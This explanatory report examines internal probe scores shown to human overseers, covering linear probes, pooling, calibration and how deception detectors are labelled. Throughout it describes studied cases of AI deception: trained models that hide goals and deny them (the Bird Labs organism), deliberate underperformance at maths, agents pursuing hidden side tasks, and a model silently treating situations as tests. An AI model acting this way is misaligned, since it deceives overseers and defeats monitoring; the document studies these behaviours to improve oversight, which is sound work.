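# Showing Human Overseers a Single Score Read from a Model's Internals: Risks and Safer Displays

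## What an internal score is and who reads it

An internal score is a single number that a small classifier computes from a language model's internal activity rather than from the text the model writes. Researchers have built scores for properties such as lying, harmful content and confidence, and these scores are easy to display on a screen. An overseer, the person who has to approve an answer before it goes out, might see "deception 0.12" in green beside the answer, and can then approve the answer, investigate it or stop it.

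An overseer may read the number as a 12% chance of a lie and the green colour as a sign that all is well. Both readings may be wrong. Somebody chose what the classifier would learn to detect, how to reduce a long transcript to one number, and where green should end. A gauge, meaning a display with one score and nothing beside it, doesn't show those choices.

### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 entries.

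A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as lying, from these lists. The simplest common version, the linear probe, has one weight for each entry plus one extra number, the bias. Suppose the list had three entries instead of thousands, and that for one token they were 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5. Suppose also that training had given a deception probe the weights 1.0, 0.5 and −2.0 and a bias of −1.2. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results:

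(1.0 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −1.2) + (−2.0 × 0.5) = 0.8 − 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.8

Adding the bias gives −0.8 − 1.2 = −2.0. This total could be any number, positive or negative, so a last step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The logistic function does this, with *z* standing for the total:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.0)) ≈ 0.12

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, large positive totals give scores close to 1, and large negative totals give scores close to 0. That is all the arithmetic behind "deception 0.12". If the third entry had been −0.5 instead of 0.5, it would have contributed +1.0, making the total 0 and the score 0.50.

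The weights come from labelled examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) ran 306 true statements through a model twice, once after an instruction that the assistant was honest and once after an instruction that it was deceptive. Because the statements were worded the same both times, any consistent difference in the activations had to come from the instruction. They then used logistic regression, a standard fitting method, to find weights that give high scores to the deceptive group and low scores to the honest one. They also tried a simpler method that needs no fitting, which subtracts the honest group's average activation from the deceptive group's and uses the difference as the weights. Larger probes read several layers at once or replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, but they also output a single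 number.

### One number for a whole transcript

The calculation above scores one token. An answer may have hundreds of tokens, and some prompts run to a million, so someone has to pool the token scores into one number. In a ten-token transcript where nine tokens score 0.05 and one in the middle scores 0.95, the mean is 0.14, the maximum is 0.95, and the last token's score is 0.05. A gauge that turns red at 0.5 would turn red only if it showed the maximum.

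The mean doesn't show how concentrated the evidence was. With 1,000 tokens and still only one at 0.95, it falls to about 0.051, which nobody would notice. The maximum keeps the spike but ignores the low scores on the other 999 tokens, so one accidental spike can get a long, harmless text flagged, and longer texts have more chances for such a spike. Last-token pooling drops every score except the last, but that score can still reflect earlier text because a model's activations at each token also draw on the tokens before it.

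In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of combining token scores matters. They built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on harmful requests attached to very long blocks of code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of these attacks. Taking the maximum of a moving average cut the misses to under 2%, but increased false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to about 14%. The design they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and gave false alarms on 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

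No pooling rule is best for every property, because the evidence for different properties appears in different parts of the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to detect conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as a request for medical advice. Rules that used every token did best and the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole situation. Bajwa and Poesio got the same result for high stakes and the reverse for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. Their sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed only near the end, so averaging diluted the signal from the word that distinguished them.

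An overseer therefore needs to know the pooling rule to interpret the score. If 0.12 is the maximum across the transcript's tokens, no token scored higher, but if it is the mean, a short passage may have scored 0.95.

### What the performance figures mean

A threshold is the score at which a display changes colour or a system raises an alarm. A score below it is called a clear reading. Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the score flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones, against 55% for the best language-model monitor in their comparison. A gauge with that threshold would have shown green for the other 57% of high-stakes conversations.

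Setting the threshold requires weighing false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless and they wanted to flag almost none of it. That is sensible for a public product, but a green light in such a system means only that the traffic was not suspicious enough to interrupt a user, and it may still be unsafe.

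AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it does not depend on any one threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. As Bajwa and Poesio note, only the order of the scores matters. Dividing every score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a probe with an excellent AUROC could give 0.09 to a blatant lie and 0.01 to a plain truth.

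A score is calibrated if its values match how often cases turn out positive, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are positive. A score of 0.12 can be read as a "12% chance of a lie" only if the score is calibrated, and the logistic function at the end of the calculation does not guarantee that. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe was imperfectly calibrated, so they treated scores near the median, rather than near 0.5, as uncertain. Calibration has to be tested, and it can be lost when the data change.

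### Deception, harmfulness and confidence

Internal scores that look identical can measure quite different things. A deception score should rise when a model states something it holds to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect such statements, using 163,016 labelled transcripts. Each probe returns a score between 0 and 1. In many of the tests, the researchers append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference between the two scores to cancel any bias from the context. One test shows why it can be useful to read a model's activations. Two specially trained models both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one is lying. With their written reasoning removed, the text doesn't reveal which one, yet one of the probes told the two apart with few errors.

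A harmfulness score rates the content of an exchange, not the model's honesty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from tricking its Claude models into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and the system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger an escalation. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a language model that needs more compute, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the exchange is flagged. In a month-long trial on production traffic, which began in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

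No overseer reads that probe's score before the decision. An alarm only triggers a second look, so the designers can make the probe very sensitive and accept more false alarms. If a sensitive probe raises no alarm, that is stronger evidence that nothing is wrong than if a probe that rarely goes off raises none. When a busy person has to read the score, designers have a reason to make it less sensitive, because every false alarm uses up some of that person's patience.

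A confidence score estimates whether an answer is correct, so a high score is a good sign. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three open models questions about company filings, then sampled eight more answers to each question. On one benchmark, 15% to 23% of answers were wrong even when all eight samples agreed with the original. On these unanimous answers, a linear probe with mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best signal from the model's output, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words, reached 0.55 to 0.63.

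Wang proposes using the probe for triage. If reviewers can check only 20% of one model's answers, selecting them by probe score would catch 45% of the model's errors, compared with 38% for a combination of output signals and 20% for random selection. The score determines which answers people review, but reviewers don't need to see it and still have to judge each answer on its merits.

### Where the idea of a dashboard came from

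Showing the number to a person is a separate step, and *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) made the early case for it. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) traces the idea to a question Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese about what to wear to a formal work event. ChatGPT addressed her as a man and recommended a suit, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. She and Wattenberg began to wonder whether the system kept an internal estimate of the user's gender, and what else it was estimating.

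Viégas and Wattenberg argued that chatbots should have dashboards, just as cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers, because people use a machine more safely when they know its internal state. A neural network with billions of parameters is much more complicated than these machines, and conversation alone may not reveal its internal state, since there may be things the system cannot or will not express. The essay rests on the conjectures that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world and that simplified readings of those models would help users. Viégas and Wattenberg singled out the network's model of the user and its model of itself, which they called the User Model and the System Model. The System Model might include features related to deception, and they thought safety readings should be as prominent as a car's low-fuel light. They called the whole argument "tentative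 and untested".

Viégas and Wattenberg also responded to the objection that the readings would be unreliable. They pointed to the screen in a Tesla, which shows the cars that the vehicle has detected. At a stop light, those cars sometimes flicker or jump between lanes, which usefully teaches drivers that the system is fallible. But a driver can check the screen by looking at the road, whereas an overseer needs the gauge precisely because there is no direct way to see deception. Viégas and Wattenberg did raise the possibility that a model might learn to fool the readout, and left it for further thought.

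A year later, their group built such a dashboard. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows what the model has inferred about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The group used Llama 2 Chat 13B and trained linear probes on conversations in which language models played various kinds of users. For each reading, the system appends the sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or the gender, and so on) to the conversation and runs the probes on the last token's activations. The panel shows the top guess for each attribute with a percentage bar, or "unknown" at the start of a chat. Users can also pin an attribute to a chosen value, which changes the model's activations and therefore its answers.

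Nineteen people tried it, asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window, then the panel, then the panel with controls. After six turns, the readings were right 78% of the time on average, whereas the same kind of probe had scored between 94% and 98% on the synthetic conversations. Across all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

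Participants liked the dashboard, and rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 out of 7. Nearly half used the controls to uncover biased answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set the socioeconomic reading to low, and got an eight-day trip. Some readings were wrong about the user but matched how the model was treating them. For example, the dashboard showed one male participant as female, and the model was suggesting dresses to him. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing such guesses about themselves.

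The finding on trust is the most relevant to sign-off, the overseer's decision that something may go ahead. Ten participants tied their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the panel, so a correct guess about a person's age or gender made them more inclined to believe the chatbot in general. That trust may not be justified, because a system can guess someone's age correctly and still give poor advice on exercise. The participants also knew their own age and could catch a false reading at once, which an overseer looking at a deception score cannot do. The study used a small, highly educated group and measured their reactions to the display, not whether it helped them make better decisions. A later experiment, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), belongs with the evidence on how readers behave.

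Weaver asks whether such a tool is for ordinary users, companies, or institutions with a duty of oversight. The answer changes what the display has to do, because an overseer who misreads a bar may release a model as a result, while a curious user loses little by the same mistake. Weaver writes that participants at a 2025 workshop on TalkTuner and similar tools worried that interfaces often simplify complex systems in ways that obscure them.

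### The case for showing the score, and two errors to fear

The plainest argument for using a probe is that it needs little extra computation. The model has already computed its activations to write the answer, so a probe only adds a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as a monitor takes about 8 billion, roughly twenty thousand times as many. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the entire two-stage system adds roughly 1% to the computation. A probe is also fast enough to score each token as it appears, so it can raise an alarm partway through an answer.

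The stronger argument is that activations can reveal information missing from the model's text. Hollinsworth and colleagues' matching denials are one example. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports another, from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Using a method that turns activations into written descriptions, the researchers found cases in which the model had taken a situation to be a test without mentioning it. An auditor who read only the transcripts could have wrongly concluded that the model would behave just as well outside tests.

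This argument has become stronger as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) concludes that methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent for Anthropic's researchers.

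How much a score adds depends on what information the overseer already has. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the signals available from a model's output into one strong error detector, then added the model's internal states, which raised AUROC by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on the other. Wang found a much larger advantage for an internal probe, 0.11 to 0.16 over a combination of output signals, but only among the unanimous answers on one benchmark. Across all answers on a second benchmark, the probe and the combination were statistically indistinguishable. Internal scores seem to be most useful where the output provides little evidence of error, and elsewhere they may mostly repeat what a careful look at the output would have shown.

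Whether a person should see the number is still an open question, and showing it risks two errors. One is premature sign-off, an error of action. An overseer who meant to read the log of what the agent did sees "deception 0.12" in green and approves without opening the log. Because most items are harmless, this usually has no bad result, so the habit goes uncorrected.

False reassurance is an error of belief, in which an overseer is more confident that nothing is wrong than a clear reading justifies. For deception, a clear reading cannot yet justify much confidence. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors in *Did you lie?* and concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. False reassurance and premature sign-off need different remedies. A rule against approving anything on a score alone can prevent premature sign-off,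 but an overseer who believes the green number may still read the log less carefully.

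## Stating what the score measures

A probe for deception only learns to separate the examples its builders gave it, and such examples seldom establish what a model intended. Its score is a proxy, much as the bispectral index, a number computed from a patient's brain waves, is a proxy for depth of anaesthesia. If the score is labelled "deception", an overseer may wrongly assume that a low score rules out an attempt to mislead. Whoever writes the label has to work out what the examples did establish and claim only that.

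### Deception and knowing falsehood

One set of results gives some support for using the word "deception". In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or answers from simple roleplaying scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding its insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

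Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the reported recall only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from individual token scores instead of each transcript's average score. With the threshold corrected, recall on the roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not change the AUROC figures.

A deeper doubt concerns what the tests contained. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector for it requires examples known to be deceptive and examples known to be honest, and they argue that the field doesn't yet have them.

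Some apparent deception may be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than a response to what someone else will think, like a poker player's bluff. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably closer to the reflex. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

Roleplay is another difficulty, because a model that says false things in character is not trying to deceive anyone. In one item from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and gaze, which suggests that it took the prompt for a fiction exercise. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test has the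 same weakness, since the model plays a trading bot named Alpha.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the instruction, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

One way around these problems is to ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes are false. Smith and colleagues think this is promising because such statements are easier to produce in an experiment, but they expect similar problems. A model can produce falsehoods by reflex, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood.

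The substitution also changes what the score covers. EleutherAI, a research organisation that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, describes a model that said Ankara is in Turkey, announced that it would now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then said Ankara is in Luxembourg. The contest's definition counts this as a lie, although nobody could have been misled. An agent can also badly distort a report of its work by leaving things out, without making any clearly false claim. A probe that detects statements the model believes are false can therefore flag harmless text and miss a misleading report.

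### The definition and data behind FIBS

Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this narrower target and defined it carefully. A transcript contains a knowing falsehood for a model *M* if the final response asserts at least one statement *s* for which

Bel_M(¬*s* | *C*)

holds, meaning that the model believes *s* is false, given the context *C*. The context is everything before the response, including the model's reasoning. Whether *s* is actually true doesn't matter. A model that wrongly thinks Sydney is Australia's capital, and answers "Canberra" to mislead, has told a knowing falsehood. If it sincerely answers "Sydney", it has only made a mistake.

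Most of the difficulty is in the word "believes", for which the researchers accept any one of three kinds of evidence:

1. *Contextual evidence.* The transcript itself clearly supports the opposite of what the model said. For example, a tool reports that three tests failed and the model then says that all of them passed.
2. *Neutral elicitation.* Some pressure in the prompt should push the model towards a false answer, and with that pressure removed, and as little else changed as possible, the model reliably gives the opposite answer.
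3. *Training-instilled belief.* The model has done well on training data that it could only have learned by absorbing the fact in question.

The criteria differ in strength. Anyone can check the contextual kind by reading the transcript. Neutral elicitation has the Gemini problem, because the pressure may have changed what the model believes. One of the FIBS tests used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint from an "answer key" pointing to a different answer. A model that switches may be lying, or it may believe the key. Training-instilled belief assumes that what a model learned in training is active in the current conversation, which is the weak point in the Bird Labs experiment.

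The training data, called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), consist almost entirely of contextual cases and well-known facts, so that the same label works for any competent model. The 163,016 transcripts fall into 28 families, and half of them contain a knowing falsehood. About 76% are conversations from existing datasets with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of "Yes" or "No". Another 18% include answers that models gave in deception games, under instructions or pressure to lie, or after a long transcript in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The last 6% cover special cases, such as assistants that misreport a tool's result. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, measured against the judgement of Claude Fable 5.

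Three features of these data matter for a label. First, the definition covers only the final response, so a model that lied earlier and then truthfully confesses counts as honest. A low score on the last reply is therefore not evidence about the replies before it. Second, the researchers describe the data as largely artificial. Third, only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning, although many current models reason before they answer.

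### What the FIBS probes detected

The main results come from tests on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, agents received an ordinary task and, in some runs, were also told to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores, as before. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest competing monitors, language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976.

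The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model. The comparison left out monitors that read the agent's reasoning. Those monitors can be much stronger when the reasoning is candid.

A label for this score would still have to specify which steps counted as positive. The researchers counted every step after the start of the side task, regardless of what the step did. A high score at step 40 therefore suggests that the agent has something to deny by then, but an overseer who searches that step for the harmful command may find nothing. The score also depends on the appended question. On BashArena, less specific questions produced false positives in long runs, so the researchers asked directly about "a hidden side task".

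Results also depended on the model. In the answer-key test, the researchers set a threshold that should have flagged 5% of honest answers. On most of the larger models, their most flexible probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest answers. On the two models that use the fewest parameters per token, two of the four probe designs flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers. A label therefore has to name the model, because the same method and training data produced a useful detector on one model and a broken one on another.

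### Bird Labs

Labels are hardest to assign when the text alone can't show which label is correct. Researchers study these cases with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal and a habit of denying it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues and were meant to hold their goals in every conversation, so their denials should always be lies. The eighth, which the FIBS team trained themselves, was the liar in the matched pair of denials described earlier. They designed it so that the same denial would be a lie in some conversations and honest in others.

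The difference was one line in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message), which gave the user's tier as "enterprise" or "free". The model was meant to steer enterprise customers who asked about GPUs (the chips that run AI models) towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having this goal, but to behave like the original model with free customers.

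The researchers put the goal into the model's weights by training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In the enterprise tier, the teacher's system prompt spelled out the goal, and the student learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and answers without seeing that prompt. In the free tier, the teacher had no such instructions, so the student learned to act as if there were no goal.

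The training worked almost perfectly. On new GPU questions, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 enterprise conversations and in none of 159 free ones. When questioned about its goal, it denied having one in all 92 enterprise interrogations and all 90 free ones. In the enterprise tier, it stated the goal in its written reasoning in essentially every case.

The researchers then removed the reasoning, appended "Did you respond truthfully?" and read the probe. They set the threshold so that it flagged no more than 2% of the model's honest denials of goals it didn't have. In the enterprise tier, the probe flagged 240 of 255 denials of the Bird Labs goal (94% recall, AUROC 0.997). In the free tier, it flagged 2% of denials of that goal, the same as the false-positive rate. An overseer who questioned the model as a free customer would almost never have seen a flag.

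The researchers suggest that the tier line activates one of two personas, and that the free-tier persona may "believe" (their quotation marks) it has no hidden goal. If they are right, the free-tier denial is sincere and the probe is correct to pass it. "No lie detected" would then be true even though the model has a hidden goal, because the same weights would promote Bird Labs to the next enterprise customer.

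In the free tier the AUROC was 0.745, well above chance, so denials of the Bird Labs goal still tended to score higher than honest denials of other goals. The difference could be a faint trace of the goal, or it could come from the subject matter, since the two groups of questions were about different things. Either way, the signal was too weak to cross the threshold.

The researchers warn that probing a model while a scheming persona is inactive may not reveal any risk, and they consider this a current obstacle to using probes for ambitious pre-release audits. So whichever explanation is right, a label should record the system prompt used for the reading, and an overseer should know which other prompts nobody has tried.

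### The dispute over hidden goals

The probe performed best on Bird Labs in its enterprise tier. The same kind of probe performed worse on the other seven organisms, sometimes much worse.

| What the model secretly does | AUROC | Lies flagged at no more than 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs (enterprise tier) | 0.997 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% |
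| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 17% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% |

The probe's median AUROC is 0.91, but its median recall is only 40%. AUROC is also a poor guide to which goals the probe will catch. The probe's AUROC is 0.90 for the self-promoting model and 0.81 for the model that assumes a female user, yet it flagged only 17% of the self-promoting model's lies and 48% of the other's. The overseer sees which side of a threshold a score falls on, and a label that gives only the AUROC would not show how many lies the probe misses at that threshold.

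These figures are part of a disagreement with Cooney and colleagues, who had reported that detectors do badly on hidden goals. They objected that many model organisms in earlier work might not be lying, since a model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it or just repeat it by rote. They trained 13 new organisms and kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that some of the beliefs affected unrelated tasks. For example, one model secretly assumed that the user was female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form, "je suis allée". When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

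A probe of the 2025 type reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but fell to 0.52 on the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. A new probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases with revealing reasoning.

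Hollinsworth and colleagues replied by running their probe on the seven organism types from that study, and got a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. They attribute between half and all of the gap to the design of their probe, which reads several layers and many tokens at once. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams used different questions and different honest answers, and because for this test the new probe could read activations from the model's written reasoning, which named the goal. The figures in the table come from the harder version of the test, with the reasoning removed.

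The newer probes rank lies above honest answers better than Cooney and colleagues found, but a clear reading is still some way from trustworthy. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Median recall of 40% is consistent with the weak hope, but signing off on a model because of a green light relies on something like the strong hope.

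The researchers also compared the probe with a simpler alternative, the model's own self-report. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how much more probability it gave to "No", an admission, than to "Yes", a denial. Across the eight organisms, self-report had a median AUROC of 0.91 and a median recall of 39%, about the same as the probe, and it was clearly better on the two gender organisms. An overseer might reasonably want to know that, on this task, the internal score detects untruthful responses about as well as the model's answer probabilities do.

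The maths case shows how hard these results are to interpret. The probe flagged 5% of that model's lies, and the researchers argue that the model may not have believed at that moment that it underperformed. When they inserted an earlier turn in which it had just given a deliberately wrong answer, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, flagged only 6% of the same lies.

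This is decent evidence, but if every missed lie can be reclassified as a sincere statement, no result would count against the probe. The oracle is only partly independent because it reads the same activations, and its AUROC of 0.80 suggests that those activations held more of a signal than the probe found. The explanation hardly matters to an overseer, because the model was still giving wrong answers on purpose and the gauge would have been green.

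### One signal or many

The score's label could be broader if all deception left the same trace in a model's activations, because testing a probe on one kind of deception would then give some evidence about how it performs on other kinds.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect deception in models that had written arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They erased the direction the probe had found from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. One round would have been enough if there were a single shared direction, but they found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger models. Two probes can therefore score equally well in testing while relying on different signals. The directions could carry overlapping information,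 so 100 directions don't imply 100 kinds of deception. The researchers add that asking a model for a wrong argument may not produce true deception.

Those signals often don't carry over to new situations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on roleplayed deception in a small Llama model and tested it on three other datasets. AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 on its reports about the trading, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the model's activations contained the information, but the roleplay probe relied on the wrong directions in them. A combination of 8 to 15 directions from the roleplay data did transfer well, but selecting them required labelled examples from the new datasets. The directions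 that the original probe weighted most heavily seemed to reflect surface features of the roleplay.

EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets and found that each probe, on at least one dataset, gave significantly lower deception scores to the deceptive examples than to the honest ones. On such data, a low score, which a display might show as a green light, would be evidence of deception.

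Other results point towards a shared signal. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. Transfer between roleplayed lies and lies in a bluffing game averaged 0.821. In both settings, however, the model is prompted to lie, so these results don't show whether the signal appears when a model lies unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests transfer between prompted and unprompted lies, and also finds that a signal can be useful for detecting deception but not for controlling it. A probe may therefore read a signal that accompanies a lie without helping to produce it.

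*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) falls between the two positions. It matches probes to 16 types of deception, and for 8 of them the matched probe ranked among the top three. Many of the probes easily detected several types, such as hoaxes and forgery, which suggests some common signal of deceptive intent. Results from FIBS also hint at this. Once the training set reached 15,000 transcripts, drawing them from more families changed the probes' average AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.015.

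The evidence supports a common component that is strong in some settings and absent or reversed in others. Nobody can yet predict which kind of setting a new deployment will be. Until they can, the label has to list the kinds of falsehood in the tests, because "deception" alone would overstate what the score measures.

### Where the cost of understanding goes

Boxo argues in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that probes only postpone the hard task of understanding how a model works. Probes appeal to busy developers because they seem to avoid that task. "Pragmatic interpretability" means using a model's internals for safety decisions without deeply understanding them, and Boxo argues that developers then need that understanding to validate the tool rather than to apply it.

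In the case of the maths organism, for example, reading the probe took very little computation. But to interpret the probe's low scores, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to use an activation oracle, generate new conversations, have other models judge them, and study how the organism phrased its reasoning. Even then, they could only say what the model probably believed.

Boxo considers probes highly reasonable for tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, where a person can read the text and decide whether the score was right. The text alone can't settle whether a model is being internally deceptive, and Boxo thinks that evaluating probes for deception will require advances in interpretability or behavioural testing. A harmfulness score is therefore much easier to label honestly than a deception score, even if both come from the same kind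 of probe.

Scoring contextual falsehoods largely avoids this problem, because overseers can check them against the transcript. This is the best feature of the FIBS design. A score labelled "contradicts what the model was told in this conversation" would need little theory to check. The problem returns when someone uses the same score to look for hidden goals, where an internal score would be most valuable.

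### A worked label

Suppose a company wants to approve a customised version of Qwen3.6-27B. An overseer asks the model whether it has hidden goals. Its answer is no, and the screen shows a low score from the FIBS probe. The company has asked this question only with the free-tier system prompt. A label the evidence supports might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Name | Signs that the model believes its last answer is false |
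| Scale | Difference between two probe readings, from −1 to 1; not the chance of a lie |
| Built on | FIBS: mostly artificial conversations, few with written reasoning |
| Tested on | Denials of hidden goals by eight specially trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B, with written reasoning removed |
| Result | Flagged 5% to 94% of lies, depending on the hidden goal (median 40%), with false alarms on no more than 2% of honest denials |
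| This reading | Free-tier system prompt only; enterprise tier not checked |
| Cannot see | Goals the model does not believe it has in this conversation; misleading answers made of true statements; omissions; intent |

The name is clumsier than "deception" but more precise. "Signs" allows for error, "believes" separates a lie from a mistake, and "last answer" makes clear that the score doesn't apply to the whole conversation. The scale needs its own line because a difference between two readings can be negative, and a bar running from 0% to 100% would misrepresent it.

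The result line gives a range because the median would hide the fact that nearly all of the maths model's lies passed. Even the range slightly overstates how well the probe works, because the researchers set each threshold using denials they knew to be honest, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model has less information. The company's own version of the model is also not among the eight, so the figures indicate what the probe can do but do not measure how it will perform here.

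The same probe would need a different label for another task. For an agent on SHADE-Arena, the name might be "Signs that the agent would falsely deny doing something unrequested", and the label would have to add that a high score doesn't identify the harmful step. If the screen has room for only one sentence next to a low score, it could show "No sign that this answer is a lie; hidden goals not ruled out."

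## Calibrating the score and testing the calibration

The sample label for the FIBS probe includes the warning that its scale is "not the chance of a lie". Turning a score into a chance takes a separate step after training the probe. Someone has to collect cases with known answers, compare the scores with how often those cases turned out positive, and correct the scores where the two disagree. Making the correction is easy, but getting the right cases is harder because a correction fitted on one kind of text often fails on another.

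### Perfect ranking, wrong probabilities

Suppose a probe scores ten answers, two of which are lies. The lies score 0.98 and 0.96, and the eight honest answers all score 0.90. Both lies outscore every honest answer, so AUROC is 1. But the scores average 0.91, so an overseer who read them as probabilities of lying would expect about nine lies instead of two. An alarm threshold of 0.95 would still flag both lies and no honest answers.

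Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, even if it ruins the calibration.

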